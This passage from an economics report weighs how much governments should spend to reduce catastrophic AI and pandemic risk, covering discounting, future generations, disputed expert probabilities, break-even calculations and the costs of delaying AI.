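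The offset could be larger, since Hammitt cites two studies in which the VSL grew faster than income. The estimated income elasticity was 1.5 to 2 in American wage data from 1940 to 1980, and 3 in surveys in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2005 and 2016. If income grows 2 percent a year, an elasticity of 1.5 cancels a 3 percent discount rate. However, two studies are weak support for a projection over a century, and an AI catastrophe might follow either very fast growth or none.

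### Discounting money and discounting lives

The usual reason for discounting applies to money. Someone who invests $100 at 3 percent has about $134 after ten years, so $100 now can pay for $134 of benefits then. Analysts can therefore discount a VSL without believing that a later death matters less. They estimate what people will pay for safety in the future, then calculate how much money today would grow to that amount.

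Robinson and colleagues note that this reasoning does not carry over to years of life. People can save or borrow money, but they can't save a year of life and get it back later with interest. In the two studies they cite, some people valued their own later years less than earlier ones, some valued them equally and some valued them more.

Leigh points out that if an analyst discounts lives themselves at 5 percent a year, one person alive today is worth more than 8 billion people 500 years from now. By the same arithmetic, Christopher Columbus was worth more than everyone alive today. Leigh thinks few people would accept either conclusion. A 2 percent rate gives a less extreme result, but one life today is still worth about 20,000 lives in 500 years.

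Discounting costs but not lives creates a different problem. Waiting then always looks better, because a government could invest its safety budget and save more lives later with the proceeds. This worry is reasonable for a hospital programme that could start at any time, but weaker for catastrophes, because a government that waits may not survive to spend the money.

Tseng, Chen and Hwang (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, test a calculation that starts with no discounting. They suppose that humanity halves its man-made extinction risk from 2026 to 2125 and could otherwise survive for up to 1.6 million years. Within the range of risks they draw from expert opinion, halving the risk adds 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival. They value each year of life at world GDP per head, about $13,000, which is lower than a VSL-based value would be.

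Tseng and colleagues tested only discount rates close to zero, so their results reveal little about the effect of ordinary rates. They wanted to try 1, 2 and 7 percent, but any rate above 0.0001 percent made the benefit negative at some levels of risk. They attribute this to the very long horizon and the model's cutoff at 1.6 million years. Discounting can shrink the benefit of longer survival but cannot turn it into a loss, so the negative values suggest a fault in the model. The paper also gives two incompatible totals for its main result, $1,315–1,831 trillion and $3,582–4,988 trillion. It supports the general point that results over long periods are very sensitive to the discount rate, but its dollar figures are not a reliable guide to what prevention is worth.

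### People who do not exist yet

"Future people" can mean children born before a catastrophe or everyone who would have lived after it. Shulman and Thornley's main estimate includes the first group but nobody who would have been born after the catastrophe. About 80 percent of the American life-years their package would save in 2035 belong to people already alive in 2025, and the rest belong to children born in between.

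Jones also leaves later generations out of the baseline, but then calculates the effect of including one. This generation is as large as the present population, and each life in it is worth twice the remaining life of an average American, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old. Adding this generation triples the value at stake and raises optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Spending rises less than the value at stake because each further dollar buys less safety and is harder to give up. When Jones varies the inputs in simulations, including the later generation raises average optimal spending from 8.1 to 18.4 percent of GDP and lowers the share of cases where the optimum is zero from 33 to 15 percent.

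Counting future people makes an even bigger difference once the model's time units are consistent. Adding one future generation then raises the value of the safety bought with the first dollar from about 40 cents to about $1.27, and optimal spending from zero to about 2.7 percent of GDP. On these assumptions, Jones's case for spending on a 1 percent risk does depend on counting future people.

Some philosophers have a different objection to leaving out future generations. They argue that the calculation may recommend enough spending and still misdescribe what extinction would destroy. Toby Ord, whose work Leigh draws on, represents the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve over time. An ordinary disaster lowers the curve, which may later recover, while extinction removes everything that would have come afterwards. Adding up VSLs misses this difference. In a world of 9 billion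 people, it makes extinction only 1.8 times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 5 billion and leaves survivors who could rebuild.

Whether that is a mistake depends on a dispute in ethics. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist have lost nothing. On the total view, a future with more good lives is better, so extinction is far worse than the deaths it causes. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional worthwhile lives have no value, and notes that people already talk about being good ancestors.

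Shulman and Thornley leave this question open, but argue that a democratic government could not keep voters' support for a policy that gave future generations overwhelming weight. Such a policy might cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sustaining, permanently isolated colonies that could rebuild civilisation. They also claim that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much.

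Shulman and Thornley's proposal still takes future people into account, through the preferences of people alive now. Refuges that help civilisation recover do little for most present citizens, so they may fail a test based on those citizens' own survival. Shulman and Thornley think governments should build them if enough people come to care about humanity's long-term future and are willing to pay for refuges. How much governments spend would depend on what present people are willing to give up for their descendants, which a VSL based on wages for dangerous jobs does not measure.

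## Disputed probabilities and unknown effectiveness

The benefit of a safety programme depends on the probability of a catastrophe and the fraction of that probability the programme would remove, and nobody has measured either. Cutting a 2 percent risk by a twentieth lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, as does cutting a 0.2 percent risk by half. For AI, forecasters' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, and there is very little evidence on how much a programme would reduce it.

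### Where the probabilities come from

Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 percent risk from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. Ord's AI figure is the product of a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 percent chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Shulman and Thornley treat the three dangers as independent, which gives a combined risk of 17 percent per century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if spread evenly. On these figures, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade is about 1 percent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

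Jones assumes a 1 percent risk from AI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent forecasts. In May and June 2026, the institute asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1 percent and 10 percent.

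In 2022 the institute also ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (trained forecasters with strong records on questions such as geopolitics) spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
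| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%, top quarter 1% or more |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid progress) |

The medians leave out most of the disagreement. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports that the tournament's estimates ran from just under one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th.

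A VSL calculation needs the chance of death, and none of these questions is about exactly that. People who permanently lose control of their future to AI may still be alive, so the researchers' 5 percent probably overstates the risk of dying. Ord's estimate probably understates it, because his definition leaves out disasters that kill billions but from which humanity recovers.

The answers also depend on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5 percent beforehand. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers 241 language models gave to the same survey question. Those models learned from human writing, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

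### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on such numbers. They consider three ways to justify a probability and think that none of them works here:

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Nothing similar enough to extinction through AI has ever happened.
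- **A tested model.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. They have no comparable model of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.
- **The forecaster's judgement.** A good record on elections says little about skill at predicting extinction, and nobody can build up a record on extinction itself.

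Even a long record of forecasts on other rare events would do little to show whether a forecaster judges tiny risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who gives the same forecasts but never a probability below 1 percent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore overstate tiny risks by a factor of thousands without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many forecasters do overstate them, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting.

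They also object on political grounds, arguing that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development.

Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They believe that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, which raises the question of how much. Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and about 70 percent two weeks before it happened, while news coverage was contradictory. The example shows that probabilities can be useful without a clear set of past cases, but it doesn't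 answer the objection about track records, because wars are much more common than extinctions.

The disagreement also makes it unclear how to combine estimates. If one expert puts the probability at 10 percent and another at one in a million, the ordinary average is 5 percent, but the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is 0.03 percent. Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. But for a cost-benefit analysis, the ordinary average is correct if each expert is equally likely to be right, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability. The main difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each expert.

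### How much a programme has to achieve

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid making a judgement about the risk. If it refuses to fund a programme, it acts as if the programme would reduce the risk by too little to justify the cost. Analysts can make that judgement explicit by calculating the break-even risk reduction, the smallest cut in risk that would justify the programme's cost. They then need to know only whether the true cut is above or below that figure.

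On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, reducing the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion. Their $400 billion package therefore breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, and they claim it would achieve at least 0.1. With their central VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the break-even reduction is about 0.025 percentage points.

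Whether such a cut is plausible depends on how much risk there is to remove:

| Risk of global catastrophe this decade | Share the package must remove, cautious inputs | Share the package must remove, central inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 62% | 25% |
| 0.05% | Cannot break even | 50% |

The top row uses the risk that Shulman and Thornley derive from Ord. If the true risk is about a twentieth of that, then under the cautious inputs the package has to remove most of the risk, which would be hard for any programme.

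Shulman and Thornley's argument for the pandemic measures, which account for about $300 billion of the cost, doesn't rely on these forecasts. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Pandemics this severe have occurred about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent only about a fifth of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weak here because the estimate is based on past cases.

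No such record exists for AI, but the AI measures are cheap. At $10 billion, they break even on the cautious inputs if they lower the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. The superforecasters' median estimate is 0.38 percent by 2100, or about 0.05 percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly, so the measures would have to remove at most 3 percent of that risk. If the risk is one in a million, even removing all of it would be worth less than a fiftieth of the cost. Most published estimates are high enough to justify spending $10 billion on AI safety, provided the spending has some effect.

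### How much spending reduces the risk

That condition is hard to check, and both main calculations assume an effect instead of measuring one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to imagine a world with practical safety measures in place. The experts thought the measures would make harms less severe, but they still put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5 percent for all 24 types of risk.

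The experts' answers can't be used directly in a VSL calculation, because the threshold for catastrophic harm was much lower. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study, catastrophic harm included events with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts also did not say how much risk a given budget would remove.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that to estimate a policy's effect, analysts need to know what would happen without it. For climate change, they can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. A world with no AI safety work is hard to imagine, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Jones's model starts from that world, since its initial risk is the chance of extinction with no safety spending.

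### When Jones's model recommends spending nothing

In Jones's model, safety spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of survival. By the paper's approximation, the best amount to spend is zero when

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), T is the number of years until the danger arrives (10), and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP (0.6). Their product is 3, so the best amount to spend would reach zero if the initial risk were about 0.33 percent instead of 1 percent. Under the exact condition, the threshold is about 0.24 percent. Spending would also stop being worthwhile if it were one-fifth as effective.

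With consistent time units, the threshold rises to about 2.4 percent, as explained in the section on large risk reductions. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent is above that threshold, but the superforecasters' median is below it, and so is the median expert's estimate of 2 percent by 2100 if progress is slow. Jones's case for large spending therefore does depend on whose estimate is right.

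Jones accounts for the uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with random inputs. The initial risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of it that can be removed is equally likely to be anywhere from none to all. The value of life ranges from $5 million to $15 million, and the effectiveness of spending and the time until the danger also vary. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP, but it is zero in 33 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent. If the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent of GDP, and optimal spending is zero in only 13 percent of the runs.

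These results show which inputs matter, but the 33 percent depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that spending is a mistake. With the risk spread evenly from 0 to 2 percent, only one run in twenty has a risk below 0.1 percent. A forecaster unsure of the order of magnitude might instead give equal weight to each tenfold step between one in a million and 2 percent. About 79 percent of runs would then have a risk below 0.24 percent, where optimal spending in the model is zero if the other inputs stay at Jones's baseline values.

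The 8.1 percent average is also not the best choice for a government that is unsure of the inputs. It averages the amounts that would be best if the government knew the inputs in each run, but a government has to choose one amount without knowing them. In the model, the benefit of safety spending is proportional to the initial risk, the removable share and the value of life. If only those three are uncertain, and independent of one another, the best choice is 15.8 percent, the same as if each were known to equal its average. If the effectiveness of spending also varies across Jones's range, the best choice is about 12 percent. Both figures use Jones's original time units.

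### Deciding without reliable probabilities

Some economists doubt that expected-value calculations work under uncertainty this deep. Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that we can't infer from past experience how likely disasters far worse than any on record are. The probability distribution therefore has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss has no upper limit, a result known as the dismal theorem.

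Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version. Let c be consumption after the disaster, and suppose that the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. If α is relative risk aversion (and greater than 1), the expected loss is finite only when

k + 2 − α > 0

With α = 3.5 and k = 1, each halving of consumption is about 5.7 times as bad but only four times less likely, so each further halving adds more to the total. With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, each halving is about 2.8 times as bad but about 5.7 times less likely, so the total is finite.

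Weitzman avoids an infinite answer by putting a finite value on the end of civilisation, using a parameter similar to a VSL. The result then depends heavily on that value, which Weitzman presumes is very large. Calculations that use the VSL already put a finite value on every death, so Weitzman's theorem can't make their benefits infinite.

Nordhaus objects that infinite losses lead to absurd decisions. Society would, for example, spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with a 1 in 10^1,000,000 chance of hitting Earth. Nordhaus also notes that the theorem does not address policy. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice between policies, however bad they are. Likewise, a high probability of extinction from AI is a reason to fund a programme only if the programme would lower that probability.

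Cass Sunstein has defended the maximin rule for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Under this rule, a government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks this can be reasonable if the worst case is catastrophic and avoiding it does not cost too much. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $1,200 per American over ten years, so it fits these conditions fairly well. Jones's baseline of about $134,000 per person is much harder to defend this way. The rule also gives no clear answer if both acting and not acting could end in disaster, for example if slowing AI in one country lets a less careful country take the lead.

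Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, might instead justify a higher VSL. Hammitt describes a result by economist Nicolas Treich that people who dislike ambiguity have a higher VSL when their baseline risk is unclear. They give more weight to the higher estimates of the risk, which raises their VSL much as the dead-anyway effect does. In one study Hammitt cites, people who lived near a hypothetical rail route for nuclear waste wanted about 1.8 times as much compensation for an ambiguous risk as for a known one. The few other studies found smaller or statistically insignificant effects.

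Treich's result assumes that the effect of the safety measure is known. If people don't know whether the measure works, ambiguity aversion may not make them willing to pay more. For AI, both the risk and how well any remedy would work are uncertain, so there is no firm case for a higher VSL. Any increase would also be small compared with the disagreement over probabilities. Even if people acted as though their chance of dying were 37 percent, the dead-anyway effect would raise their VSL by at most about 60 percent.

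### Lives lost by waiting

Both main calculations cover spending on safety while AI development continues. A policy that slows AI has another drawback, because delaying new treatments may cause deaths.

In a 2024 paper, *The AI Dilemma*, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for economic growth of 10 percent a year. Jones reports that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality. Additional income matters less as people get richer, whereas longer lives offset the years that people might lose. For example, someone with 40 years left who cares only about expected years of life would accept up to a 20 percent risk of immediate death if surviving meant living 50 more years instead.

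Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers the interests of people alive now. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of the paper's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

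Delaying advanced AI could lead to many deaths, as a rough calculation shows. About 3 million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in about 300,000 more deaths. Shulman and Thornley's 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of global catastrophe saves 181,500 lives in expectation, so the delay would have to lower that risk by about 0.17 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses.

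Counting years of life instead of lives makes delay look better, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old. If each of the 300,000 would have gained ten years, the delay loses 3 million years of life. The 181,500 people would gain about 44 years each, or 8 million years in total, so the break-even cut falls to about 0.04 percentage points.

The assumption that AI would prevent a tenth of deaths is as speculative as the estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore applies to both sides of the calculation, because no past cases show how many lives AI will save or how much safer a year's delay would make AI.
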